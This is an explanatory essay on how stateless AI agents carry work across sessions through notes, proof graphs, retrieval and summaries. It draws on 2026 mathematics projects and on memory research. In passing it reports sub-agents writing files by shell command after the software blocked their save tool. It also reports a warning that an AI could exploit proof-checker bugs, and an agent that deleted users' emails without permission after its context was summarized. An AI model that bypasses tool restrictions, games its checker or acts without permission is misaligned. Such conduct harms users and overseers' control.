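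E2-pairs read E2's proof, two referees' verdicts and the independent derivation, then produced no visible output for 91 minutes. It spent the next hour on numerical experiments, which contradicted the forecast. After another 24 minutes without visible output, it wrote down a new inequality. The transcripts include a data field that gets longer with more hidden reasoning, and about 80% of the field's length for the run came from these two periods. Until E2-pairs began saving its results, most of what it had worked out was in its chain of thought, which no other agent could read.

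The improvement over E2 comes from a worst case that cannot occur. E2's bound allows for the possibility that every positive eigenvalue equals 4/3. In the experiments, the worst case always had an eigenvalue of 1 for each zero on the line and 2 for each pair off it. Montgomery had used the fact that a zero's multiplicity m, the number of times it counts, is a whole number, so that

m² ≥ 2m − 1

But this is just another way of writing (m − 1)² ≥ 0, which is true of every real number, including eigenvalues. E2-pairs found a version for matrices that keeps the zeros on the line separate from the pairs. Applied to the zeta function, it gives

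n ≥ 4 × (sum of eigenvalues) − 2N − (sum of their squares)

which is 4N − 2N − 4N/3 = 2N/3. These two sums alone cannot prove more. With 2N/3 zeros on the line and N/6 pairs very close to it, the eigenvalues add up to 2N/3 + 2 × N/6 = N and their squares to 2N/3 + 4 × N/6 = 4N/3, exactly as required. In a test on the actual zeros at heights around 1,000 to 2,000, the new method certified between 61% and 63% of them, and E2's between 38% and 40%.

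At 11:51 on August 4, E2-pairs saved the inequality and a five-line proof in its report, which then ran to 71 lines. Four minutes later, a server error ended the run in the middle of a response. The report did not yet contain the application to the zeta function or the conclusion of two thirds.

The coordinator listed the files of the agent E2-pairs, read the report, checked the proof and worked out that it led to two thirds. Less than eight minutes after the error, it restarted E2-pairs with a checklist for the remaining work. The software restored the agent from its saved transcript, and E2-pairs finished the application in eleven minutes, skipping one checklist item that it had found a way to avoid.

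This recovery was possible because the report showed the coordinator what E2-pairs had found, and the transcript let the agent continue. Because the model is stateless, software can restart the agent hours later on another machine by sending the transcript again.

E2's brief had told it to put all substantive reasoning into files. When E2 tried to save its report with the usual tool, the software blocked it because sub-agents were supposed to return their findings as text. E2 wrote the file with a shell command instead, and E2-pairs did the same with its own report. If they had relied on final messages, the coordinator would have received only an error notice from E2-pairs and would have had to restart it without knowing that it had found anything.

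A referee then accidentally tested how much a new instance needs to know. It received only the statement of the inequality and had to prove it before reading anything else. It did so in under two minutes, and the final paper uses its proof. E2-pairs had taken about three hours to find the inequality, but the result could be written in a few lines that another instance could use at once. Another referee was at least 99% confident in the inequality but only about 40% confident in the whole two-thirds result, because so much depended on the earlier calculation from the primes.

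### What a thousand earlier agents left behind

The first session had left a ledger of 106 ideas that had survived its tests. The coordinator read a one-line summary of each at the start and decided that none was a partial proof. Each was a known theorem reworded, a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, a numerical check, or a near-tautology. From then on the ledger served as a list of ideas not to repeat.

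Anthropic found nothing in either argument that derives from the first session, with one possible exception. Several entries described the hypothesis in terms of the signs of a finite matrix, and the coordinator had read them about twenty hours before it proposed E2's direction. The logs are not enough to determine whether these entries influenced the proposal.

This is some of the best evidence for Patel's side. A thousand agents had worked on the problem, and the next attempt gained little from them except a list of dead ends. A mathematician who had tested 650 ideas would probably also have a better sense of which kinds of idea fail and why. This comparison may overstate the human advantage, however, because many months of human work on famous problems also produce only a list of dead ends.

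A wrong verdict on such a list can also do harm. E2-pairs concluded that its method could show only a third of the zeros to be both on the line and simple, meaning that they count once. The published paper gets two thirds for these zeros too, using the same inequality but handling repeated zeros differently. If the coordinator had put the agent's verdict on a list of things not to try, later agents might never have looked for a better result.

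The second session succeeded through a chain of agents that built on one another's work, from R4 through the coordinator and E2 to E2-pairs, whereas the first had relied on many brief attempts. One would expect this difference from Mirtaheri and colleagues' results on long and short chains of thought when each step depends on the one before. But the two sessions were not a controlled comparison, because the later agents also ran for hours, had better briefs and knew which 106 ideas to avoid. A single success could also owe much to luck.

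Byrnes could accept all of this without changing his mind. The inequality was new, but it relied on decades-old concepts that Claude had learned in training, so a five-line proof was enough for other instances to understand it. The record shows that agents can pass on a new argument and complete it through written hand-offs, but it contains no example of a model building up a new set of concepts that would take a person weeks to absorb.

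It remains unclear how much the result depended on Sumner. Anthropic's announcement describes his messages as mostly encouragement, while the detailed account calls his part "thin in content and decisive in direction". He restarted the project after the first session failed, asked for the new ideas that brought R4's finding back into use, and set the target of two thirds. The coordinator had ignored that finding for twelve hours while receiving many messages from other agents, so it had many chances to return to it without his prompting. But his requests contained no mathematics, and the coordinator had guessed the last one in advance. A short program that asked for new directions whenever progress stalled might have done as well, but nobody has reported running the same project without a person in the conversation.

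## Whether success in mathematics carries over to other work

Three days after a Claude agent saved the inequality behind the two-thirds result, a small team at Anthropic set other Claude agents to work on a much larger project. It was one of several projects in 2026 that needed far more text than a context window can hold. In some, people did little more than choose the problem, but in one a mathematician guided the model for months. All of them were in mathematics, which may be the field where a lack of memory does the least harm.

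### A shared graph for Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof, 129 pages long, in 1995. The agents had to formalize the proof, or rewrite it in Lean. A project at Imperial College London has been working on the same task since 2024 and has funding until 2029. The agents took eleven days, from August 7 to August 17. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, their proof contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code. People sometimes commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but the only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

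Earlier attempts had failed. Anthropic reports that the agents made some progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. *Prove2Me* (2026), by DAPLab, the Columbia University group that developed the software for the successful run, adds that the agents lost track of which results depended on which and duplicated work. Workers without memory would be expected to fail in this way, and Anthropic credits the later success to better records.

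The new software, Prove2Me, stores a project as a graph. Each node, or card, holds one theorem statement and links to the statements its proof relies on. Agents read the graph to decide what to prove next. A proof may use the linked statements before anyone has proved them, because Lean checks each card against only the statements directly below it. Once agents have proved everything below a theorem, the platform marks that theorem as proved. Anthropic found the graph particularly helpful for "mitigating memory degradation" and for letting many agents work in parallel.

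Each agent therefore needed to know only a small part of the project, and none had to read the whole proof. The run as a whole produced about six billion output tokens, enough to fill a million-token window 6,000 times.

Lean can confirm a proof, but agents still had to judge whether a statement was true before spending time on it. They usually reviewed one another's statements first. On the last day, a reviewer approved a false lemma, and another agent found a counterexample by computing a case the reviewer had only argued about. On the ninth day, agents found a false statement at 10:10 a.m., corrected it, and had proved the whole branch containing it by 12:54 p.m.

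Working on isolated cards also led to duplication. By Claude's own later assessment, about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file word for word, and more than 300 files declare the same basic lemma. The repetition doesn't affect the proof's correctness, but people who had worked side by side for eleven days would probably have noticed it much earlier.

The agents followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument, so they knew the proof strategy from the start. The run is strong evidence that stateless agents can coordinate a very large project, but it provides little evidence about whether they can discover something new.

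### Ten thousand agents on the Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize Problems, which carry a $1 million prize each, is to determine whether a fluid in three dimensions that starts out moving smoothly can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without bound in a finite time. Proving any one of four official statements would solve the problem. In statements A and B, no outside force acts on the fluid, and its motion always stays smooth. In statements C and D, a smooth outside force is allowed, and the motion can break down.

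OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. A vortex then spirals inward, shrinking and speeding up without limit, while the total energy stays finite. This resolves the prize problem but leaves open whether a fluid can break down without an outside force. Williams reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, announced a stronger solution in November.

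OpenAI's agents ran on an unreleased model and reached their proof about 88 hours after the first agent started. The successful group had about 10,000 agents that could message one another. Work on the Navier–Stokes problem took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens, or roughly 13 million tokens per agent if this group wrote most of them. With a window of a million tokens, most of an agent's own writing would no longer have fit in the window by the end. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems OpenAI attempted would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which makes the Navier–Stokes share about $6.5 million.

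Results passed between groups of agents as text. Nearly 100 agents had first solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from other Millennium problems and put that solution into their prompts. Later the staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on. The group that found the proof had received such a prompt. The staff decided where to put more agents and when to pool results, but OpenAI doesn't describe them contributing any mathematical ideas.

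OpenAI switched the agents to a further trained version of the model partway through the project, so the project does not cleanly test fixed weights. OpenAI does not attribute that training to the agents' work on the problem. Because the intermediate results were kept in text, a model with different weights could read them and continue the work, which is an advantage of storing them that way.

The dispute over credit also bears on memory. Alpöge and Buckmaster had been working on a closely related problem and had used OpenAI's products. OpenAI denies having looked at their work. It says it thinks it unlikely, but cannot rule out, that de-identified data from their use helped improve its models. If it did, some of what they wrote would have reached the model through its weights.

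### From a single prompt to months of guidance

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, more than 370 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model solved or made progress on about 9% of them.

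These results count against the idea that a model needs coaching through every new problem. They are not evidence about learning from experience, because a model that forgot everything after each problem would have done just as well.

Much more carried over in the work on the Riemann hypothesis, though a person did a good part of the work of transferring it. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The code is 17 million lines long. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a letter in which Alpöge described how he and Claude had divided the work. Alpöge had Claude combine two very different ideas from a simplified "toy" setting, then guided it to the real setting that most resembled the toy one. He wrote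 that Claude "far outpaced me" from there.

Alpöge's example concerns a sum over the primes up to a number X. Claude suggested a chain of √X theta lifts, which carry highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. For primes up to a million, the chain would have 1,000 lifts. He thought this one suggestion would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

Alpöge's timeline of the advances that led to the proof starts with one of OpenAI's results of October 6 and ends on November 16. That result was only weeks old, so it is unlikely to have been in Claude's weights, and Claude probably got it from its context window.

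The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, argued that current AI could not have found the proof alone. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (2026), he pointed to months of guidance from an exceptionally talented mathematician. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* also says that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding it.

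Alpöge also supplied a memory that Claude lacked. Over those months he could learn which kinds of suggestion from Claude were worth following and apply that judgment in each new session. The proof therefore shows what a stateless model can do alongside a mathematician who remembers earlier sessions, but it is weaker evidence of what the model could do with only its own notes.

Marcus went further and argued that if AGI had arrived, the work would not have needed a human guide. This may be right about the Riemann hypothesis, but it does not explain the Navier–Stokes proof. For that proof, OpenAI describes only decisions about where to send agents and what to show them.

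### Why mathematics suits a system without memory

A mathematical problem can be stated completely in text. An agent that has the statement of a theorem and the definitions behind it has everything that determines whether the theorem is true. An agent that has worked on the problem for a week may have better ideas about how to prove it, but a new agent can work from the same facts.

Finished lemmas also stay true, so a project can store them and never return to them. Suppose that a proof needs ten lemmas and that an agent proves each in one attempt out of ten. The chance of getting all ten right in a single attempt is

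(1/10)¹⁰ = 1 in 10 billion

If software saves every lemma that an agent proves, each lemma takes ten attempts on average, and the whole proof takes about 100. All of the gain over working without saved lemmas comes from the stored results, because the agents are no better at proving each lemma.

Building on stored results works only if those results are reliable. If each of the 29,511 theorems in the Fermat proof had an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, about 30 would be wrong on average, and the chance that all were right would be less than one in a trillion. People rarely keep office notes that are 99.9% accurate. They get by because most notes don't have many others depending on them, and because someone who remembers the office's work notices when a note looks odd.

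Stored results can stop working when something they depend on changes, as happened in the Fermat project. After the run, Anthropic moved the proof to newer versions of Lean and of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. The move changed 26% of the proof files, and 19% needed individual repair, even though the theorems were still true. In most jobs the facts themselves change, and no compiler identifies the notes that are no longer true.

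Marcus stresses that most other fields have no equivalent of Mathlib, which contains over two million lines of mathematics that hundreds or perhaps thousands of people wrote over many years. The agents started with a large external memory that others had already checked, whereas the files on a company's shared drive are seldom checked.

### How good the checker has to be

The third advantage is that a computer can reject wrong proofs, which lets a system succeed by trying many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

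1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 5,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3%. A system can thus be almost certain to succeed eventually without learning anything from its failures.

But something has to find the few right answers among thousands of wrong ones. Let e be the share of wrong answers that the checker passes by mistake, and suppose that it passes every right one. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

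p / (p + (1 − p)e)

If the checker wrongly passes 1% of failures, 5,000 attempts produce about 5 right answers and 50 wrong ones that also pass, so only about 9% of the accepted answers are right.

| Wrong answers that the checker passes | Wrong answers accepted in 5,000 attempts | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 500 | 1% |
| 1% | About 50 | 9% |
| 0.1% | About 5 | 50% |
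| 0.01% | About 0.5 | 91% |

A 1% error rate would be excellent for a human reviewer but far too high here. Two checkers that each pass 1% of wrong answers would together pass 0.01% if their mistakes were unrelated. But two instances of the same model may miss the same errors, so adding a second may help less than this calculation suggests.

The more often a model succeeds, the less accurate its checker needs to be. If one attempt in ten succeeds, a checker with a 1% error rate makes 92% of accepted answers right. Models could therefore improve a good deal at open-ended work such as business without an equivalent of Lean, which checks mathematical proofs.

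The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. A model with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 across many problems might always solve one problem in every thousand and never solve the others, even with 5,000 attempts at each. In August, Claude tried 650 ideas without success in its first session on the zeta function.

Lean comes close to a checker that never passes a wrong answer. For the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed that the formal statement was the right one, that the code compiled and proved exactly that statement, and that the proof was valid. Two of the programs they used have themselves been proved, assuming set theory, never to accept an invalid argument. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed retraction,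 while several without one had.

Aaronson also warned that the Lean proof checker has had bugs that allowed proofs of 0 = 1, and that a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit such bugs. A model that makes thousands of attempts can find a fault in the checker instead of a right answer. This danger is greater when the checker is a customer survey or another language model.

Even a perfect proof checker verifies only the proof it is given. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. The Lean proof establishes the theorem, but a reader who wants to trust the written proof still has to check it separately.

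### Work that gives slow or unclear answers

Williams suggests that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. A wedding planner has to know which relatives are not on speaking terms, which the family has probably never written down. The plan may also have to change because the caterer cancels or the guest list grows. A model could draft 5,000 seating plans in an afternoon, but the couple can test only one of them, at the wedding.

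Memory matters more in such work because the problem statement leaves out so much. A planner who has run forty weddings knows that a certain venue always starts dinner late. A system without lasting memory needs a note to know this. Agents discover that a lemma is false when they fail to prove it or find a counterexample, but they may discover that a note about a venue is outdated only when dinner starts late.

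Both kinds of work exist outside mathematics. Marcus quotes Jeremy Kahn's remark that solving the Riemann hypothesis does not help anyone negotiate a contract or work out a corporate tax return. The tax return is more like mathematics, because its rules are written down and software can check the sums, although it may take years to learn whether the tax authority accepts a doubtful deduction. A negotiation depends a lot on what the other side would settle for, which they have good reason to hide.

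Mathematics also has open-ended parts. Lean accepted every line of the Fermat proof, but Claude judged that the code would fail most of Mathlib's mechanical entry rules, that it was not readable as mathematics, and that its versions of famous theorems were too narrow for general use. Over 900 files exceed Mathlib's limit of 1,500 lines. The agents' goal was a complete proof, and they might have written better code if asked. But no program could have checked whether a mathematician would find the result illuminating.

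### Two readings of the same results

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety writer who has warned about superintelligence for decades, takes the Riemann proof as a sign of much broader ability. In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, he expects the methods to generalize to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", which he thinks includes making AI better at making AI. People had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the warning sign, so Yudkowsky thinks one can no longer explain AI's successes by saying that it solved the famous problems that happened to be easy for it.

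A developer can use a test to select the best of many attempts while a model is in use, or to supply the reward when training the next model. Training this way puts skill at the tested task into the weights before release, so the model needs no memory of its own to have that skill. If most valuable skills could be tested in advance, statelessness would matter little.

Some parts of AI research fit this description well. A computer can measure in minutes whether a new program runs faster, and a small training run can show within hours whether a method reduces errors. It takes six months to find out whether an assistant improves over six months in a real office. A laboratory could study many offices at once, but it could run only two such studies in sequence each year.

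In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) consider advanced AI transformative, but expect the speed of human and organizational change to limit its effects more than progress in capabilities does. This could be true even if models had perfect memory, since a hospital would still need time to change its procedures. A performance gap between work that a computer can check and open-ended work would be more relevant to whether statelessness holds models back. Marcus sees signs of such a gap, since methods that rely on checking have helped more in mathematics than in other fields.

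Such a gap would not show that missing memory is the cause. Developers train models heavily on tasks with automatic tests, so models should be better at those tasks with or without memory. If memory were the main obstacle, models should do well on open-ended tasks that fit into one session, such as judging a single essay, and fall behind mainly on those that take months.

Marcus also compares the Riemann proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, an astonishing feat that led to little else. The comparison is weak because Deep Blue could only play chess. The Fermat run used a general-purpose model, and the October manuscripts came mostly from single prompts on very different problems.

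The Navier–Stokes work also weakens the claim that such results depend on a formal checker. By OpenAI's account, the agents reached their proof after 88 hours, and formalizing it in Lean took another 17, so they must have been able to recognise a good argument before Lean had confirmed all of it. That judgment might carry over to law or engineering, where people also argue in prose, but it would carry over less well to questions that no argument can settle, such as whether an audience will like a joke.

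Yudkowsky and Marcus both expect AI to do best where tests exist, but they disagree about how much important work people can make testable. Drug design has become partly testable, because simulations and laboratory assays predict some of what happens in a patient. Nobody has a comparable test for whether a manager's decision will keep a team together for the next two years.

### What fixed weights did not prevent

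These results show that a system built on a stateless model can finish a project much longer than its context window and can do more than repeat what people already know. Gwern's explanation that models fail at long tasks because their weights are frozen also needs qualifying. The Fermat project lasted eleven days, but the graph divided it into tens of thousands of short tasks, each with its own check. Models may still fail, for the reason Gwern gave, at long tasks that nobody can divide in this way.

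The claim that workers have to improve on the job is harder to assess. The Fermat agents proved about 1,000 theorems a day over the first two days, about 2,000 a day over the next four and almost 4,000 a day over the last five, for a total of 29,511. One agent took just over two hours to finish a step that the project had estimated would take weeks, mostly because a proof it had written two days earlier already contained the hard part.

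This apparent improvement with experience came from the growing store of finished theorems, and an agent without access to it would have been no better on the last day than on the first. Later theorems may also have been easier, or more agents may have been at work. Improvement of this kind may still be what matters to an employer, but a human team would have gained better judgment as well as a library, and could have taken that judgment to its next project.

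The results do not settle Byrnes's argument about new concepts. The Fermat agents relied on mathematics from the 1990s and earlier, which training had already put into their weights. The Riemann proof could be a better test. Williams quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March that such a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between previously unconnected areas. A new connection between concepts that Claude already knew would be compatible with Byrnes's argument. Alpöge describes his argument as a descendant of an older one by Stepanov, which sounds more like this kind of connection. Byrnes would find it much harder to explain a new body of concepts that Claude had built up over weeks and then used fluently from notes. Mathematicians will have to find out which of the two the 17 million lines contain, and Aaronson expects that to take years.

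## Notes, retrieval and summaries as a substitute for memory

No tool checks notes about customers, deadlines and ways of working for errors the way Lean checks proofs. Whether such notes can replace memory depends on how much of an agent's experience reaches its later sessions, and on what happens when the notes are wrong.

### From one session to the next

Suppose a coding agent spends an hour finding out that a company's tests fail unless a certain database is running. For a later session to benefit, the agent has to judge the discovery worth keeping, write it down clearly and save it where later sessions can reach it. Software or a later agent then has to find the note at the right moment and put it into the context window, and the model has to act on it. If each of these five steps worked 90% of the time, the discovery would help in only about 59% of the sessions that needed it (0.9⁵).

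Current products differ mainly in who writes the notes and how much of them each session receives. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, every session of Claude Code begins with a fresh context window. The software then loads instructions that users write in files called CLAUDE.md, along with notes that Claude writes based on the user's corrections and preferences. It loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes (about 6,000 tokens) of Claude's notes. Anthropic adds that Claude treats all these files as context and is not forced to follow them, so users who want to block an action have to set up a separate check.

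In Claude's chat product, memory is a list of short files on different topics, which users can read, edit or delete. Since August 2026, Claude has updated these files during conversations instead of summarizing each conversation afterwards, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Claude can also search past chats. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes memory as turning Claude "from a stateless chat interface into a knowledgeable collaborator", although the model itself is still stateless.

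ChatGPT's memory has gone through three versions. OpenAI's *Dreaming* compares the first, from 2024, to someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else. Those notes also went out of date. In 2025, OpenAI added a background process that goes through past chats and selects information to save. The June 2026 version also revises memories, so that a note about a coming trip to Singapore becomes a note about a past one. According to OpenAI's own figures, cited in Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, factual recall rose from 67.9% to 82.8% within a year. Accuracy over time rose from 52.2% to 75.1%, so the newest version still fails about a quarter of the tests of whether its memory is current.

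### Summarizing a session that has grown too long

When a session approaches the limit of the context window, the scaffold usually prompts the model to summarize the work so far, discards the rest and continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction. *KVMem* (2026) explains why some loss is unavoidable. If two different sessions lead to the same summary, the model can no longer answer any question whose answer differs between them.

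*You don't need long context* (2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps tossing a coin. Each result takes one bit to record, so a summary of 1,000 tokens, at up to 16.6 bits per token, can hold at most about 16,600 results. After more tosses than that, the agent can't look up every result. If it needs only the number of heads, a few digits are enough. A summary is therefore a prediction of what the agent will need later in the session, as *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes it. Keeping the full history in a file and searching it on demand avoids the prediction, but then the agent has to search well.

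Heavy compression loses a lot when any detail might matter. In a test in *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), 2,000 facts about drugs were replaced with a summary of about 3,000 characters, or about 1.5 per fact. Claude then answered 8 of 20 questions correctly and said the information for the other 12 was gone. It gave no wrong answers, so the loss was easy to notice.

Agents lose much less when the results of their work are saved in files. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, ran agents on long tasks such as replicating a research paper, and varied how early the scaffold summarized. This made no measurable difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, even though GPT-5.4 averaged at least 15 summaries per run at the earliest setting. The agents could reread their own code, so they needed little from the summary.

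Summaries preserved the rules for the task less well. In one benchmark, agents had to rebuild a program without copying it, going online or deriving their version from the original. These three rules appeared only in the first message. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule and the tenth omitted about two, even though the prompt asked the model to preserve constraints. In 44 real coding sessions, summaries lost 6% of users' requests about what to build, but 36% of their instructions about how to work and 37% of their instructions about what to leave alone.

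An agent can do harm when a summary of its history omits a rule. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, told an agent running on an open model to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until the user said so. In all 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before the software summarized its history. Afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of these the summary had left out the rule. When the user repeated the rule after the summary, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, so the missing rule was probably not the only cause. In the session that Wang and colleagues illustrate, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them.

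A simple remedy for much of this loss is to have a separate component collect such rules and attach them to each summary. In Wang and colleagues' tests, this preserved over 90% of the rules, compared with an average of only 17% for ordinary summaries.

### Searching stored passages

Software can also store everything and search it when needed. It usually converts each stored passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It then converts the current question the same way and puts the passages with the closest lists into the context window. Nothing disappears from the store, but the model receives only a few passages, without the surrounding text. When two passages conflict, their similarity to the question also doesn't show which one is still true.

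*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) tested this on agents that handled refunds, server settings and calendars. In the hardest tasks, a user agreed on a refund in one session, changed the amount in a later one, and then asked the agent to pay it. Without memory, the agents almost never succeeded.

| Memory | Success when a fact had changed |
|---|---|
| Search for similar passages | 30% to 95%, depending on the model and the kind of task |
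| Summary that a model rewrites after each session | 80% to 100% |
| List of facts in which new values replace old ones | 70% to 100% |

Claude Sonnet 5, a more recent model tested only on refunds, scored 75% with search and 100% with each of the other two methods.

Even when the search put the latest value into the model's context window, the model did not always use it. GPT-4.1 mini, an older small model, acted on the value in only 30 of 55 such cases. The true share was probably somewhat higher, because the measure missed some cases in which the agent had reformatted the value. Outdated values often appeared next to the current one, with no dates to tell them apart.

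### Files that an agent rewrites

An agent can instead keep files that it edits itself, as Claude Code does. When a deadline moves, the agent replaces the old date, so later sessions get only the new one. But this loses the history, including the reason for the old entry.

An agent's history matters most after a mistake. *AMBER* (2026) reports on web agents that overwrite their memory at each step. When the environment rejected an action, the rejection was still in memory two steps later in only 26% of runs, and five steps later in fewer than 1%. These agents repeated a rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 times for agents that only added to their notes.

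A good notes file has to drop facts that have changed and keep a record of what failed. This takes judgment, because a note such as "the server rejects large files" could describe a lasting limit or a fault that somebody fixed the next day.

### When notes do more harm than good

Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *TEPA*, tested what happens when facts stored in memory stop being true. An agent had to choose the right tool for each of 160 tasks, and partway through, the tool that had worked stopped working. In the 40 tasks after the change, an agent whose memory kept every old entry active succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 31% for an agent with no memory. An agent using TEPA, a memory that withdraws an entry once new evidence contradicts it, succeeded 95% of the time.

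A simple fixed program made the decisions in this test, so the result does not show how often a real language model would follow an outdated note. But the same logic applies to other agents. If an agent retrieves an outdated note in 40% of its tasks and follows it half the time, it gets 20% of its tasks wrong for that reason alone. Memory does more harm than good once these failures outnumber the tasks that the agent gets right only because of correct notes.

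Zhou and colleagues also tested a real model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, on questions about facts that had changed. It answered 58% correctly when old entries stayed active and 89% when new values replaced them. But on questions that required combining several facts, TEPA scored 4%, compared with 8% for the memory that kept everything. In a separate test on changing user preferences, even the best version of TEPA did no better overall than having no memory.

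After a note is corrected, other notes that an agent derived from the old version can remain in memory. If a supplier moves its delivery from Friday to Tuesday, a separate note to place orders by Wednesday becomes wrong too. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026), accuracy was 90.7% when the original fact was corrected but such conclusions stayed in memory, and 99.6% once they were gone.

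Users of current products can run into a similar problem. Anthropic notes that deleting a conversation does not delete the memory entries Claude made from it. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* tells users who want to remove information to delete the saved memory, the original chat and every other source where it appears.

Researchers have paid much less attention to repairing memories than to building them. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classified 435 works on agents that keep lasting state. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving information and 200 with writing it, but only 66 with forgetting and 27 with rollback (undoing the effects of a bad entry). None reported how often agents recovered from corrupted memory or what resources recovery took. Ding and colleagues call the counts rough estimates. They searched specifically for work on rollback and related subjects,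 so such work may make up an even smaller share of the whole field.

### What notes save and what errors cost

Even so, notes can be very good value. Suppose that an agent needs one million tokens to discover a lesson, such as how to get an old accounting system to export its data, and 2,000 tokens to reread it. It needs the lesson in 100 tasks. Without notes, it uses

100 × 1,000,000 = 100 million tokens

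With a correct note, it makes the discovery once, writes it down and rereads it 99 times:

1,000,000 + 2,000 + 99 × 2,000 = 1.2 million tokens

Suppose the accounting system sometimes changes, so the note is wrong for a fraction w of the later tasks. If the agent notices every time and works out the answer again, each later task takes 2,000 + w × 1,000,000 tokens on average.

| Notes | Tokens for 100 tasks | Tasks done wrongly |
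|---|---|---|
| None | 100 million | 0 |
| Always right | 1.2 million | 0 |
| Wrong 1% of the time, agent notices | 2.2 million | 0 |
| Wrong 10% of the time, agent notices | 11.1 million | 0 |
| Wrong 50% of the time, agent notices | 50.7 million | 0 |
| Wrong 10% of the time, agent does not notice | 1.2 million | About 10 |

If the agent notices the errors, even a note that is wrong half the time cuts token use by about half. The notes in the last row save 98.8 million tokens but lead to about ten mistakes because the agent misses some errors. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the notes are worth having only if each mistake costs less than about $100. A badly formatted export probably costs less than that, but a wrong tax return could cost far more.

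The example has only one note. Five hundred notes of this length could fill a million-token window and leave no room for the task, so an agent with that many has to search or summarize them, and either method loses information. Loading more than necessary also costs money. In Mishra and Mishra's simplest refund tasks, each session cost about 40% more with a list of facts than with no memory, and 2.7 times as much with full transcripts of the earlier sessions as with no memory.

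### The case for notes instead of new weights

*Prosaic Continual Learning*, a forum post from early 2026, argues that context and notes can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. After each task, the model would write a few short notes that always stay in its context window, and detailed documentation that it can look up when needed. According to the post, this does not yet work very well, and it suggests that models are bad at writing and using notes. To write a good note, a model has to work out what it knows only from the current session and guess how a new instance will understand what it writes.

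The post proposes training for this skill. A model would finish a task and write notes. New instances would then get those notes and attempt the same task, similar tasks and unrelated ones, and the reward would depend on the combined results. Including unrelated tasks should teach the model when to ignore a note. The post presents this as a sketch that its writer had not tested.

In the post's illustrative calculation, a model with a million-token window keeps half of it free for the current task. If it does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of short notes after each, the other half is full after 50 days. By then the developer may have released a better model, which could inherit the notes and shorten them. If the model added only 1,000 tokens a day in total, the space would last 500 days.

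The calculation shows that space need not be the main obstacle, but current products allow much less of it. The notes that Claude Code loads automatically would reach their limit after about six such tasks.

The post distinguishes having the right information from being more intelligent, and predicts that only new models will bring gains in intelligence. One commenter objected that expertise is more than access to information, because most of what experts know has become part of how they think and they don't need to look it up. The commenter added that a person who relies too much on notes can "start to feel like a goldfish". The post's writer replied that people may need to absorb knowledge this way only because they can hold about ten things in mind at once, and that a model that can hold a million tokens might not need to.

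This reply addresses how much a model can hold in its context window, but not whether the model uses what is there. GPT-4.1 mini had the right value in its window and failed to act on it in nearly half the cases. More capable models will probably make this mistake less often, but a larger window would not by itself prevent it.

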